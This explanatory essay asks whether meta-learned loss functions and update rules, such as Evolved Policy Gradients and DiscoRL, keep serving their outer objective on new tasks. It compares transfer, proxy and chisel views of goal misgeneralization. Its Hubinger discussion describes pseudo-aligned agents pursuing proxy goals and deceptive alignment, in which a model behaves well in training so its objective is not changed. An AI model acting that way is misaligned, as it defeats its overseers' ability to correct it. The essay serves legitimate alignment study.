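# Do meta-learned loss functions and update rules keep serving their outer objective off-distribution?

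## Background: learning a learning rule in two loops

In meta-learning, or "learning to learn", a program finds part of a learning algorithm that a person would otherwise write. Most neural networks learn by a human-written rule, a formula that turns errors or rewards into small changes to the network's weights. In meta-learning, a second, slower process searches over such formulas and keeps the ones that train good networks. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of a neighbouring field, traces the idea to Schmidhuber's work of 1987 and Thrun and Pratt's of 1998.

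The search evaluates a rule only on the tasks it includes. People then want to use the rule on other tasks, for longer, or with bigger networks, where it may or may not keep producing the results it was selected for.

### Policies, rewards and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state, or observation) and takes an action, and the environment answers with a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the function that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network with weights $\theta$. One run from start to finish is an episode $\tau$, and its return is the total reward collected along the way, usually with later rewards counting for a little less:

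$$R_\tau = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The aim of training is to find the weights with the highest expected return.

A loss function is a number that training drives down. The computer works out the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and moves the weights a small step the other way. The return can't serve directly as a loss, because it depends on what the environment does, and the learner usually has no formula for the environment to differentiate. Policy gradient methods get round this. They run an episode and then make the actions the agent took more probable, in proportion to the return that followed:

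$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R_\tau \sum_{t=0}^{H} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Take a robot that makes one choice, left or right, with even odds. It goes right and earns 1. With a standard way of turning scores into probabilities and a step size of 1, one update raises the chance of going right from 0.50 to 0.73. Had it earned −1, the chance would have dropped to 0.27, and a return of 0 would have changed nothing. In practice designers replace the raw return with an advantage, a measure of how much better an action did than the agent expected, because raw returns are noisy. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular hand-designed method, also limits how far the policy can move in one update.

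The reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier on the update. An ordinary policy network takes states as input, not rewards, so removing the reward function after training would not change the agent's behavior.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Now let the update rule have adjustable parameters of its own, $\phi$. The inner loop trains one agent with the current rule. It starts from fresh weights $\theta_0$, lets the agent act, applies the rule to the experience $D_k$ from that round, and repeats this $N$ times:

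$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + U_\phi(\theta_k, D_k), \qquad k = 0, \dots, N-1$$

Throughout all this $\phi$ stays fixed. The outer loop then scores the trained agent by its true return, uses the score to adjust $\phi$, and begins again with another task and another untrained agent. It is looking for

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0 \sim p(\theta_0)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{M},\, \pi_{\theta_N}} \left[ R_\tau \right]$$

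The best rule under this formula is the one whose trained agents earn the most on average, over tasks $\mathcal{M}$ from a distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$ and over starting weights. The quantity inside the brackets is the outer objective. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018), which evolves a loss function, uses essentially this formula, and *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) also includes the average over starting weights explicitly.

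The true return appears only in the outer formula, and $U_\phi$ need not contain a reward term. The outer loop optimizes $\phi$ only for a high return after the agent has followed the rule for $N$ rounds.

Finding a good $\phi$ takes a lot of computation because $\phi$ affects the return only through a whole training run. One method, evolution strategies, adds random noise to copies of $\phi$, trains an agent with each copy and shifts $\phi$ toward the copies whose agents did best. The other main method computes a meta-gradient by differentiating through the inner updates, but memory limits usually rule this out over a full run. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that researchers commonly score the policy after a few updates instead, which gives a biased estimate of its final performance. So $\phi$ can be selected on short-run performance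 rather than the score in the formula.

What the outer loop learns also depends on which episodes are scored. If the agent's first few episodes don't count, the outer loop can favour more risk-taking in early exploration, as Beck and colleagues point out, because failures there don't lower the score. If every episode counts, the agent has to collect reward from its first step.

### What the outer loop can produce

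Researchers use the two-loop recipe to make rather different objects, and much confusion about "meta-learning" comes from running them together.

A meta-learned policy is the most direct product of the outer loop. In MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), the outer loop looks for starting weights from which one or a few ordinary, hand-designed policy-gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. In RL², the policy is a recurrent network, which carries a memory, the hidden state, from step to step. The outer loop trains the network's weights across many tasks, and the memory carries over from one episode to the next. At test time the weights are frozen, but the agent still adapts because its experience changes the hidden state. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this as an inner algorithm that runs in the network's activations and can keep learning after the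 weights are frozen.

With a learned loss function or update rule for reinforcement learning, the outer loop freezes $\phi$ and a new agent learns from random weights, so the outer loop stores nothing in the policy. The rule may be a complete loss, as in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, or a network that reads a stretch of the agent's experience and outputs targets for its predictions and actions, as in the work of Oh and colleagues. It may also be only a learned reward. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), the outer loop learns an "intrinsic" reward function, and a standard policy gradient trains the agent on it.

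A learned optimizer works at a lower level. It takes a loss, such as an image classifier's error, and its gradient, and computes how far to move each weight, replacing hand-designed formulas such as Adam or SGD (stochastic gradient descent). In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network to do this on a wide range of tasks, using about four thousand TPU-months of computing (a TPU is a Google chip for machine learning). Its outer objective is a low training loss, not a return. They scored the loss at the end of training, and the resulting optimizers reached lower final losses, though the loss could plateau or, in extreme cases, rise for a while along the way.

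| Product | Frozen at test time | Still learning at test time | Where the current task comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (MAML) | The starting point | The policy's weights, by ordinary policy gradient | The task's own reward |
| Recurrent policy (RL²) | All the weights | The hidden state only | States, actions and rewards the network reads |
| Learned loss or update rule | The rule's parameters $\phi$ | All the policy's weights, from scratch | Whatever the rule takes as input, which may or may not include reward |
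| Learned optimizer | The optimizer's parameters | All the weights of the network it trains | The loss that the user supplies |

The discussion below relies heavily on the last column. A recurrent policy brings its learned behavior to a new task in frozen weights. A learned optimizer has little influence on what the task is, since the user specifies it each time. Learned losses fall in between. Reward-reading rules receive the new task's reward, while reward-free losses receive only inputs such as states and actions.

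### What counts as off-distribution

The outer formula averages over tasks and starting weights for a particular number of updates. These three make up the meta-training distribution, and changing any of them can take a rule outside it.

The mildest change is a new task or target of a familiar kind. OpenAI's explanation of its evolved loss gives the example of a family of tasks, "move gripper to target location [x, y]", where each pair of coordinates is a single task. A target outside the range of the training targets is only slightly off-distribution. A new class of task is a bigger change. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) tested learned rewards and learned advantages, and both worked well when only the settings of a task varied. On classes of robot-arm task absent from meta-training, both still improved randomly initialised policies, but success rates were considerably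 lower than on the training tasks.

The reward function may also change while the world looks the same to the agent. Most rules that take reward as input can at least detect this. A reward-free loss can't, unless the change also shows up in its inputs. Beck and colleagues note that research on adaptation without rewards assumes the agent doesn't need reward information to identify its task.

A rule may not run at all in an environment with new kinds of observations and actions. A loss that takes a robot's joint angles as input cannot process the pixels of a video game. Oh and colleagues avoided this problem by designing a rule that takes as input the reward and the agent's outputs, including the probability of the chosen action, but never the observation or the action itself.

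Training runs can also be longer than those used in meta-training. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) presents an optimizer that was meta-trained on 160-step runs and then used to train language models for 100,000 steps. This success seems atypical. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) argue that meta-training on short runs, as is common in the field, often leaves learned optimizers unable to compete with hand-designed ones.

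The last kind of change is a different or larger network. Learned optimizers often apply the same small computation to every weight, so they can run on a network of any size, though they may not train it well. These changes also tend to occur together. *Celo2* (2026) meta-trained an optimizer on small image networks, then tested it on an ImageNet classification task 30,000 times larger than its training tasks, over runs 25 times longer. If the optimizer had failed there, no one could have told from the result alone which change was responsible.

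### Two gaps between the outer objective and the agent

Here, a learned rule rewards a behaviour when its updates make that behaviour more likely, whether or not the rule contains anything called a reward. The first gap is between the outer objective and what the rule rewards. The outer loop compares rules only by the returns their agents earn during meta-training, so it cannot choose between two rules that do equally well there but differ elsewhere.

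Beck and colleagues give the example of a company that develops a robot chef in laboratory kitchens, where it computes the reward from expensive sensors that detect scratched counters and water damage. Customers' kitchens have no such sensors. The company can use the reward in the outer loop and leave it out of the inner loop, and the robot may then learn to maximise reward by maximising things that correlate with it. How well this works in a customer's kitchen depends on whether the correlation still holds there.

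Learned intrinsic rewards are useful because they differ from the true reward, for instance by rewarding early exploration. An agent with limited experience often earns more true reward when it trains on a proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) credits this point to Singh and colleagues. The concern is how well the proxy works in other environments.

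The second gap is between what the rule rewards and what the trained agent pursues, and it exists even without meta-learning. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but going right had earned as much in training as seeking the coin and was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

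In a two-loop system, the learned rule can diverge from the outer objective, and the trained agent can diverge from the rule. Suppose a robot trained with a learned loss earns almost nothing on a new task. The loss may have favoured the wrong behaviour there, and the robot learned that behaviour. Or the loss may have favoured the right behaviour, and the robot picked up a habit that happened to coincide with it during training. A low test return can't distinguish these cases because it measures the combined effect of both gaps. To separate them, one could run the frozen rule on behaviour whose true return is already known and check which behaviour it strengthens, then put the trained agent in situations where the suspected habit conflicts with the behaviour the rule strengthens. A high return doesn't prove that both gaps are absent either, because a proxy may not yet have diverged from its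 target.

With a learned optimizer, the first gap is narrower because the user supplies the loss. The optimizer can minimize that loss poorly, and it can influence which of many low-loss networks training produces, but it is much less able to replace the loss with a different objective.

### Goal divergence and competence failure

Low returns also come in two kinds. In goal divergence, the trained agent competently achieves something other than the outer objective, like a courier who has memorized a customer's address and keeps delivering parcels there, promptly and undamaged, after the customer moves. In competence failure, the agent achieves nothing in particular, like a courier who gets lost in a strange city and delivers no parcels.

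The research literature mostly calls these failures "capability misgeneralization" and "goal misgeneralization". In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both in a single agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe those penalties. It scored much worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

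Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the agent could still do the intended task in the new setting and its behaviour fits some other goal. The agent doesn't have to represent that goal internally. Langosco and colleagues also propose a numerical test that separates the two kinds of failure.

In a two-loop system, the learned rule itself can also cause incompetence. Training may stall, crash or run so slowly that the agent never becomes good at anything, in which case it hardly has a goal. The distinction between incompetence and competent pursuit of the wrong goal also matters for remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world works and a separate model of what is rewarding. Improving the world model would probably reduce incompetent failures. But if the reward model is biased,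 the same improvement could make things worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

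## Three views of what a learned rule does when the task changes

Researchers who build learned rules mostly expect them to transfer to new tasks, because hand-written losses do (the transfer view). Some AI safety researchers expect the outer loop to leave a proxy for its objective in the rule, which will show once conditions change (the proxy view). Others think a loss is a tool for shaping an agent and holds no objective that it could keep or lose (the chisel view). One person can reasonably hold parts of all three views.

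### The transfer view

People use PPO's loss both to play Atari games and to control robots. *Evolved Policy Gradients* gives this as the reason to meta-learn a loss instead of a policy, arguing that if well-designed losses work on almost any task, a learned loss may too.

Hand-written losses transfer well to new tasks. PPO's formula, for example, contains nothing about any particular game, so when the game and its payoffs change, the same formula trains a different policy. A policy, by contrast, contains many details of the game it was trained on.

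The separation between the rule and the agent also matters. RL² keeps the policy and the learning procedure in one recurrent network, so the outer loop can raise the score by storing solutions to the training tasks there. If every training maze has its exit in the north, for example, storing "go north" raises the score. With a separate rule, each new agent starts from random weights and the rule can influence it only through updates, so the rule must at least be able to train an agent. Oh and colleagues object to the older approach on similar grounds, because an algorithm that shares a network with the agent works only for that agent's architecture.

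Separation isn't enough, because a loss that takes the agent's position as input could still push every new agent north. Removing the position from the inputs prevents this. Oh and colleagues kept observations and actions out of their rule's inputs partly to prevent overfitting, where a rule fits its training environments too closely to work elsewhere.

Another line of support comes from searches that produce a readable formula. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched over graphs of simple operations that compute a loss. Starting from nothing, on simple control problems and gridworlds (small maps of squares), the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, one of the basic ideas of the field. An agent that learns this way keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the return it can expect from each state, and corrects it by the error

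$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its current state, then collects 1 and reaches a state from which it expects 12 more. Ignoring the discount, its first estimate was 3 too low, so it raises that estimate a little. The formula contains nothing specific to gridworlds, and a handful of toy tasks was enough to pick out a rule that people use nearly everywhere.

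Co-Reyes and colleagues also started the search from DQN, a well-known algorithm for Atari games. They call their learned algorithms domain-agnostic, and highlight two from this search that worked well on other control tasks, gridworlds and Atari games. This performance is good evidence for the transfer view, although the search was restricted to short general-purpose formulas, which have little room to store facts about a task compared with a neural network that reads states and actions.

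Another argument is that a learned loss could match the designer's goal better than a hand-written one. Ordinary methods optimise short-term returns, so an agent can settle early into mediocre behaviour. Designers respond by adding exploration bonuses, whose weights they must tune for each task. The outer loop scores the agent at the end of training, so it can learn how much exploration is useful. *Evolved Policy Gradients* compares the hoped-for result to a person learning the violin, who can hear a screech and know the stroke was wrong without a teacher. But an ear trained on ordinary music would mislead the player in a piece that calls for a screech.

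Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) have taken the transfer view furthest with DiscoRL. A neural network defines the loss from the agent's predictions and rewards, and the outer loop improves that network using a large population of agents in different environments. They report that the rule works in unseen environments and gets better as the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments increase. If that trend holds, poor transfer is mostly a sign of too little meta-training. Adding environments could help because a shortcut that works in five may fail in a sixth, and the outer loop would then stop favouring it.

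The comparison with hand-written losses has weak spots. PPO receives the current task's reward, and some learned losses don't. PPO's formula is also easier to interpret than a network's weights. In simple settings, temporal-difference learning's predictions have been proven to converge on the expected return. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their 2020 rule has no such guarantee and could in principle cycle or diverge. They also warn that a rule may pick up unintended bias from its training environments, though they think this is hard for a rule that gets no domain-specific information except reward. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey, reports that learned losses generalise to substantially different tasks, but adds that the evolved loss works only for a small family of tasks at a time.

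### The proxy view

The proxy view starts from that kind of bias and treats it as the normal result of selection. Its best-known statement is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper considers what happens when training produces a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. That internal objective is the mesa-objective. The training process is the base optimizer, and the score it uses to choose among models is the base objective. Programmers write down the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training.

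Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective is to reach a door:

$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent reached a door} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent reached something red} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two functions always agree in training, but they differ in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. If the agent goes to the blue door there, Hubinger and colleagues would call it robustly aligned. If it reliably goes to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, meaning its objective matched the base objective only on past data. It may also get lost. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about the pseudo-aligned case, which is a goal divergence.

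There are two reasons to expect a proxy instead of the real objective. First, many objectives fit the same behaviour on a limited set of tasks, and only one is intended. Second, a proxy can be easier to learn, as running right apparently was in CoinRun. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger says that when two models behave identically in training, the training process's inductive biases (its built-in tendency toward some solutions over others) determine which one training produces.

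*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) argues that reward functions, whether hand-written or learned, often mix things people want for their own sake with things that are only a means to them. A learned loss seems especially prone to this, because the outer loop selects it for training agents quickly, and rewarding useful intermediate steps is a good way to do that. If walking robots always had to lift their feet in the training tasks, a loss that rewards foot-lifting would score well, and it might keep rewarding it in a robot that should be skating.

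The theory of mesa-optimization doesn't apply directly to learned rules, as Hubinger and colleagues say in their paper, which covers only mesa-optimization. They use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". In meta-optimization an outer loop searches deliberately, whereas in mesa-optimization ordinary training produces an optimizer one level down because searching happens to help with the task. A learned rule comes from meta-optimization, and any mesa-objective in a two-loop system would be in the trained agent.

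The argument about selection still applies, because it requires only a search that selects candidates by their results on a limited set of tasks, and the outer loop is such a search. Learned losses are in one respect a clearer case than trained networks. It's hard to establish whether a trained network searches for anything internally, but the inner loop is certainly a search, and its criterion is the learned loss, a separate function in the code. If that loss favours a proxy, the inner loop will train agents toward the proxy.

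The alignment researcher Jan Leike's definition of inner misalignment comes closer to reward-free losses. *What is inner alignment?* starts from RL² but assumes that rewards are available only during training. The policy works on a series of new problems, receiving observations but no reward. After each problem, the training process uses the total reward the policy would have earned to improve it. To do well, the policy has to pick up on observations that correlate with reward, so it ends up representing a reward function implicitly in its weights. On Leike's definition, the policy is inner misaligned if this implicit reward function doesn't match the desired one on the problem it faces at test time.

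His toy example is a slot machine with several arms. Pulling an arm returns a list of numbers $o$ instead of a payout, and the hidden reward is $r = f(o)$ for some fixed function $f$. The policy learns an approximation of $f$. Suppose each arm shows two numbers and the reward is the first. In training the two are always equal, so a policy that goes by the second number does just as well. At test time, one arm shows (1, 0) and another shows (0, 1). The policy settles on the second arm and earns 0 on every pull instead of 1. It doesn't discover the mistake because it never observes the reward. Only the observations have changed since training, and $f$ is the same.

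A reward-free loss would itself contain the approximation of $f$, so every agent trained with that loss would inherit the error. The definition applies much less to a reward-reading rule, because the rule receives the desired reward as an input, though it could still respond badly to that reward.

In Leike's other examples, a language model is trained to play new board games from written rules. It has to extract each game's goal from the description, so if users describe a game in an unfamiliar way, such as in another language, it may misunderstand the goal and plan well toward the wrong one. The model can also cause the change itself. If it uses toxic language, some players may leave, and those who remain may like different games whose winning conditions it misreads.

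Leike thinks the problem is solvable with fairly simple techniques. If people trust a reward function on the new distribution, they can retrain the policy there. This requires reliable ways to evaluate what the policy does and to detect when the distribution has changed. In high-stakes settings, it also requires safe exploration, so that the policy doesn't do something terrible before it is retrained. People need most of this anyway to specify the right reward. He adds that a reward model trained on human feedback must be updated as the distribution changes, or the policy will overfit to the outdated model.

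Retraining a learned loss would mean running the outer loop again on the new tasks, which takes a lot of compute. If a trusted reward is available on the new task, it's often simpler to optimize it directly with PPO. Retraining makes most sense in cases like the robot chef, where the company could build a typical customer's kitchen in its laboratory, install the sensors there, retrain, and ship the result to kitchens without sensors.

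Hubinger is less reassured by continued training. On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked him why developers can't train on the distribution they will deploy on. He answered that every new data point is a small deployment, because the model has to act on it before any correction arrives. Continued training therefore adds feedback but doesn't remove the need to generalise. That's fine for mistakes that can be undone, but he is concerned about those that can't, such as one model's failure pushing others into unfamiliar situations where they fail too. He also describes deceptive alignment, in which a model realises that it's in training and behaves well so that nobody will change its objective. The loss network in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, whose layers have between 10 and 32 units, seems too small to do this, but a large agent trained with a learned rule might be able to.

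### The chisel view

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks much of this debate misunderstands what a loss is. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward generally isn't what reinforcement learning agents optimize, and that in many setups it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He develops the idea in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, arguing that a loss supplies a sequence of gradients on the data the network actually encounters, and that each gradient changes the network a little, including how it will behave on inputs it hasn't met. When a designer rewards an agent for putting away trash, the update strengthens the computations that led to that action, but it doesn't copy the reward function into the agent as a goal.

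A loss therefore doesn't have to resemble the result. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about lifted paws as such, but rewarding them reliably leads to a dog that stands on command. Turner compares the loss to a sculptor's chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. For learned rules, a mismatch between what the loss favours and the outer objective isn't a defect by itself, so the foot-lifting loss could still be an excellent way to produce walkers.

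Turner distinguishes four meanings of "loss function": the physical computation, the mathematical function, a function that "represents" a goal, and something that an agent cares about keeping low. He would keep the first two, drop talk of representing goals, and ask people to specify what an agent is supposed to care about. In slides on what reward corresponds to in natural agents, de Font Reaulx describes a similar tension between two demands on reward, that it provide update signals and that it be something the agent is trying to achieve. On the chisel view, the loss only has to provide the updates.

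So asking whether a learned rule "keeps its objective" on a new task can mislead the investigation. If the foot-lifting loss is used to train a new robot with shorter legs, anyone with the code can compute which updates it produces when the robot stumbles, but there may be no fact about whether it is still "aiming at" walking. The rule is a function that the outer loop fitted to the inputs of meta-training, and its output on unfamiliar inputs depends on how that fit extends. A training run that stalls and one that produces a robot marching in the wrong direction are then both ordinary failures to generalise. Turner considers predicting and controlling how AI systems generalise to be the central problem in alignment.

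Turner is partly criticising a plan for building safe AI, which is to capture what people want in a loss function and train an AI to care only about that objective. A designer who meta-learns a loss doesn't need agents that care about the loss, only agents that earn a high return. On any new task where someone can compute the return, it therefore makes sense to ask whether the rule still produces such agents. The chisel argument does undermine the further conclusion that, if the return is low, the rule contains a wrong objective.

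The chisel view also doesn't make bad outcomes less likely. An agent can still come out of training with a goal that nobody intended, but on this view the goal wasn't copied from the loss. Hubinger and colleagues would agree with much of this. They separate what a system was optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. People designed bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a bottle cap isn't trying to do so. Turner also reports that Rohin Shah, a fellow alignment researcher, compares the idea that training optimizes a network to get reward to Newtonian mechanics, and the chisel account to quantum mechanics, which is more faithful but harder to reason with. If Shah is right, describing learned rules in terms of proxies is a useful approximation, and the practical question is where it fails.

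### Four questions on which the views part

**Does the rule receive the current reward?** *Evolved Policy Gradients* argues that an agent can do without it if the agent can identify the task some other way within the distribution it was built for. Proponents of the proxy view would stress "within the distribution", because outside it a reward-free loss can rely only on its implicit reward function. On the chisel view, reward is one input among several, and the test is whether the updates change appropriately when the task does. All three views therefore predict trouble for a reward-free loss if the reward changes in a way the agent's other inputs don't reveal. They disagree more about rules that read the reward, which should transfer well according to the transfer view but could still carry subtler proxies according to the proxy view.

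**How general are the rule's inputs and its training tasks?** A loss that takes positions as input can learn to favour a particular place. A rule that takes only rewards and the agent's own outputs can't, but it might still come to depend on the usual size or delay of rewards. According to the transfer view, this dependence will fade as designers add more varied environments. According to the proxy view, it may fade, but any finite training set will still contain some correlations that nobody thought to vary. Performance on unseen tasks, measured as the training set grows, is the most direct evidence available.

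If the outer loop scores agents after $N$ updates, it hasn't selected for what the rule does in later updates. Those who expect transfer tend to see this as an engineering limit that a longer or differently arranged outer loop can remove. On the proxy view, quick improvement is a proxy for lasting improvement, and a rule that produces the first may not produce the second when training continues. The chisel view gives no reason to expect any particular behavior after update $N$, including continued learning.

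Leike grants that it's unreasonable to expect a policy to guess which of two equally good generalisations its designers had in mind. He is referring to the maze experiment of Koch, Langosco and colleagues, in which agents had to choose between two features of their old target. He worries that a failure to generalise can leave a policy "competently optimizing for the wrong goals". If agents trained with learned rules mostly stall or crash on new tasks, describing them in terms of proxies and mesa-objectives adds little to saying that the rule doesn't work there. If they become skilled at the wrong thing, "failure to generalise" is accurate but omits the skill that makes the failure dangerous.

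## Losses that never see the reward: Evolved Policy Gradients

Evolved Policy Gradients (EPG) is useful for examining whether a learned rule needs the current reward, because the same method produced losses with and without reward as an input. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues from OpenAI, UC Berkeley and MIT left reward out of the loss's inputs when an agent could tell what to do without it, and included it otherwise.

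### One round of the search

The outer loop in *Evolved Policy Gradients* uses evolution strategies. Each round, or epoch, goes as follows.

1. The outer loop draws 64 vectors of random noise, $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_{64}$, each with one number for every parameter of the loss. It multiplies each vector by a small constant $\sigma$ and adds it to the current parameters $\phi$, which gives 64 slightly different losses.
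2. It sends each of these losses to four workers, so 256 workers run side by side. Every worker draws its own task from the family, such as a one-legged hopping robot with a heavy body and low gravity, and creates a new agent with random weights.
3. The agent acts, and at regular intervals its weights take small steps down the gradient of the loss that its worker received.
4. The worker runs the trained agent for three more episodes and returns the average true return. The score of a loss, $F(\phi + \sigma\varepsilon_v)$, is the average over its four workers.
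5. The outer loop moves $\phi$ toward the noise vectors that scored well:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta \cdot \frac{1}{V\sigma} \sum_{v=1}^{V} F(\phi + \sigma\varepsilon_v)\, \varepsilon_v$$

Here $V$ is the number of noise vectors, 64, and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the loss had a single parameter, set to 2.0, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and only two noise values, +1 and −1. Agents trained with the parameter at 2.1 earn 120, and agents trained with it at 1.9 earn 80. The sum is 120 − 80 = 40, dividing by $V\sigma = 2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ gives 200, and with $\eta = 0.001$ the parameter moves from 2.0 to 2.2. The team's code uses the rank of each score instead of the score itself, so one unusually high return can't dominate the update.

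Each loss gets four workers because tasks differ in difficulty. With one worker each, a mediocre loss that happened to get an easy robot could outscore a better loss that got a hard one.

For the hopping robot, the team ran 3,000 epochs. Each agent trained for 8,192 steps, and the whole search took roughly six billion simulated steps. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Evolved Policy Gradients* objected that the comparison with PPO hides this computation. PPO starts from scratch on each new robot, while EPG starts with a loss already evolved on billions of steps from other robots.

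### What goes into the loss

The loss is a small neural network. For each step the agent takes, it receives the observation, the action, an end-of-episode flag, and the probabilities the policy gives to the possible actions. The gradient reaches the agent's weights through these probabilities. The network also computes a summary of the agent's recent steps by sliding small filters along a stored stretch of experience, and it receives a few memory values that change during training and can carry information for longer than that stretch.

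Reward isn't among these inputs. Evolved Policy Gradients found that the loss at each step depends most on inputs from that step, but also somewhat on inputs from the whole stored stretch, including later steps. The loss for an action can therefore depend partly on what happened afterwards, as an ordinary return does.

A network with random parameters makes a useless loss, and at the start all 64 variants would probably train equally hopeless agents. To get the search going, the team blended in PPO's loss:

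$$\hat{L} = (1 - \lambda)\, L_\phi + \lambda\, L_{\text{PPO}}$$

Evolved Policy Gradients lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 over the first 500 epochs. PPO uses the reward, so the earliest agents in the search trained on reward directly. For the remaining 2,500 epochs, and in every reward-free test, agents trained on the learned loss alone. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether EPG fails without this initial help, which matters for finding a loss from scratch.

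### Training without reward

*Evolved Policy Gradients* tests EPG on families of simulated robots. Its appendix lists what varied within each family and which losses received the reward.

| Family | What varies between tasks | What earns reward | Is reward an input to the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomHopper, RandomWalker | Gravity, friction, body mass, limb thickness | Moving forward | No |
| RandomReacher | Limb lengths | Being close to a target | No, but the observation includes the target |
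| Fetch (a robot arm) | Target location | Being close to the target | No, but the observation includes the target |
| DirectionalHopper, DirectionalHalfCheetah | Whether forward or backward movement pays | Moving in the paid direction | Yes |
| GoalAnt (a four-legged robot) | Target location, starting rotation | Moving toward the target | Yes, and the observation leaves the target out |

In the four reward-free experiments, EPG agents learned faster than PPO agents and reached higher returns, although PPO received the reward at every step and EPG never did. Each robot was new but came from the family that the outer loop had trained on. The tests also lasted exactly as long as the inner loops of meta-training, so they could not reveal the crash that can come with longer training.

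The comparison somewhat favours EPG because PPO's updates used small batches, 64 steps on the hopper and 32 on the arm. Evolved Policy Gradients acknowledges that PPO inherently has trouble when each batch holds few samples. The curves support the narrower claim that a loss specialised to a family of robots can beat a general-purpose one when experience is scarce.

EPG did much worse in an independent test. *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) evolved EPG losses on pairs of dissimilar environments, with up to a billion steps of experience. A loss evolved on a running cheetah and a hopper trained new cheetahs to an average return of −571 and new hoppers to 20, while PPO reached 1,455 and 1,894. So the loss failed even on the two robots used to evolve it. But a billion steps is only about a sixth of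 what the original team used for the hopper alone. The original team also thought a loss for walking ants was unlikely to be any use for a game like Space Invaders, and a cheetah and a hopper may already be too different to share a loss.

The learned loss also differs from PPO. An early version of the experiments compared the gradients that the two losses produced on the hopper and the reacher, and found a rank correlation of about 0.5, where 1 means that the losses put all the weight changes in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The agreement was only partial, perhaps because the evolved loss had learned to encourage exploration or to make better use of small batches, but the correlation doesn't show which.

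Suppose someone keeps the same batch of experience but reverses the sign of every reward. PPO's first gradient step on that batch would also reverse, because it depends on how much better each action did than expected. The learned loss would give the same gradient as before, so its correlation with PPO's gradient would drop from about 0.5 to about −0.5.

### Why DirectionalHopper needed the reward

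In DirectionalHopper, half of the robots earn reward for hopping forward and half for hopping backward, and a robot can't tell from its observations which direction is rewarded. "Evolved Policy Gradients" therefore added the reward to the loss's inputs.

They had no real choice. A loss without reward can't treat the two halves differently, so it trains the same agent $\theta_N$ in both. If the reward is simply speed in the paid direction, the score the outer loop computes for any such loss is

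$$\tfrac{1}{2} J_{\text{forward}}(\theta_N) + \tfrac{1}{2} J_{\text{backward}}(\theta_N) = \tfrac{1}{2} J_{\text{forward}}(\theta_N) - \tfrac{1}{2} J_{\text{forward}}(\theta_N) = 0$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Every reward-free loss scores zero, whether it produces champion hoppers or robots that fall flat on their faces, so the outer loop has nothing to select on. If the reward also included a bonus for staying upright, that bonus would decide everything, and the outer loop would favour losses that train robots to stand still safely.

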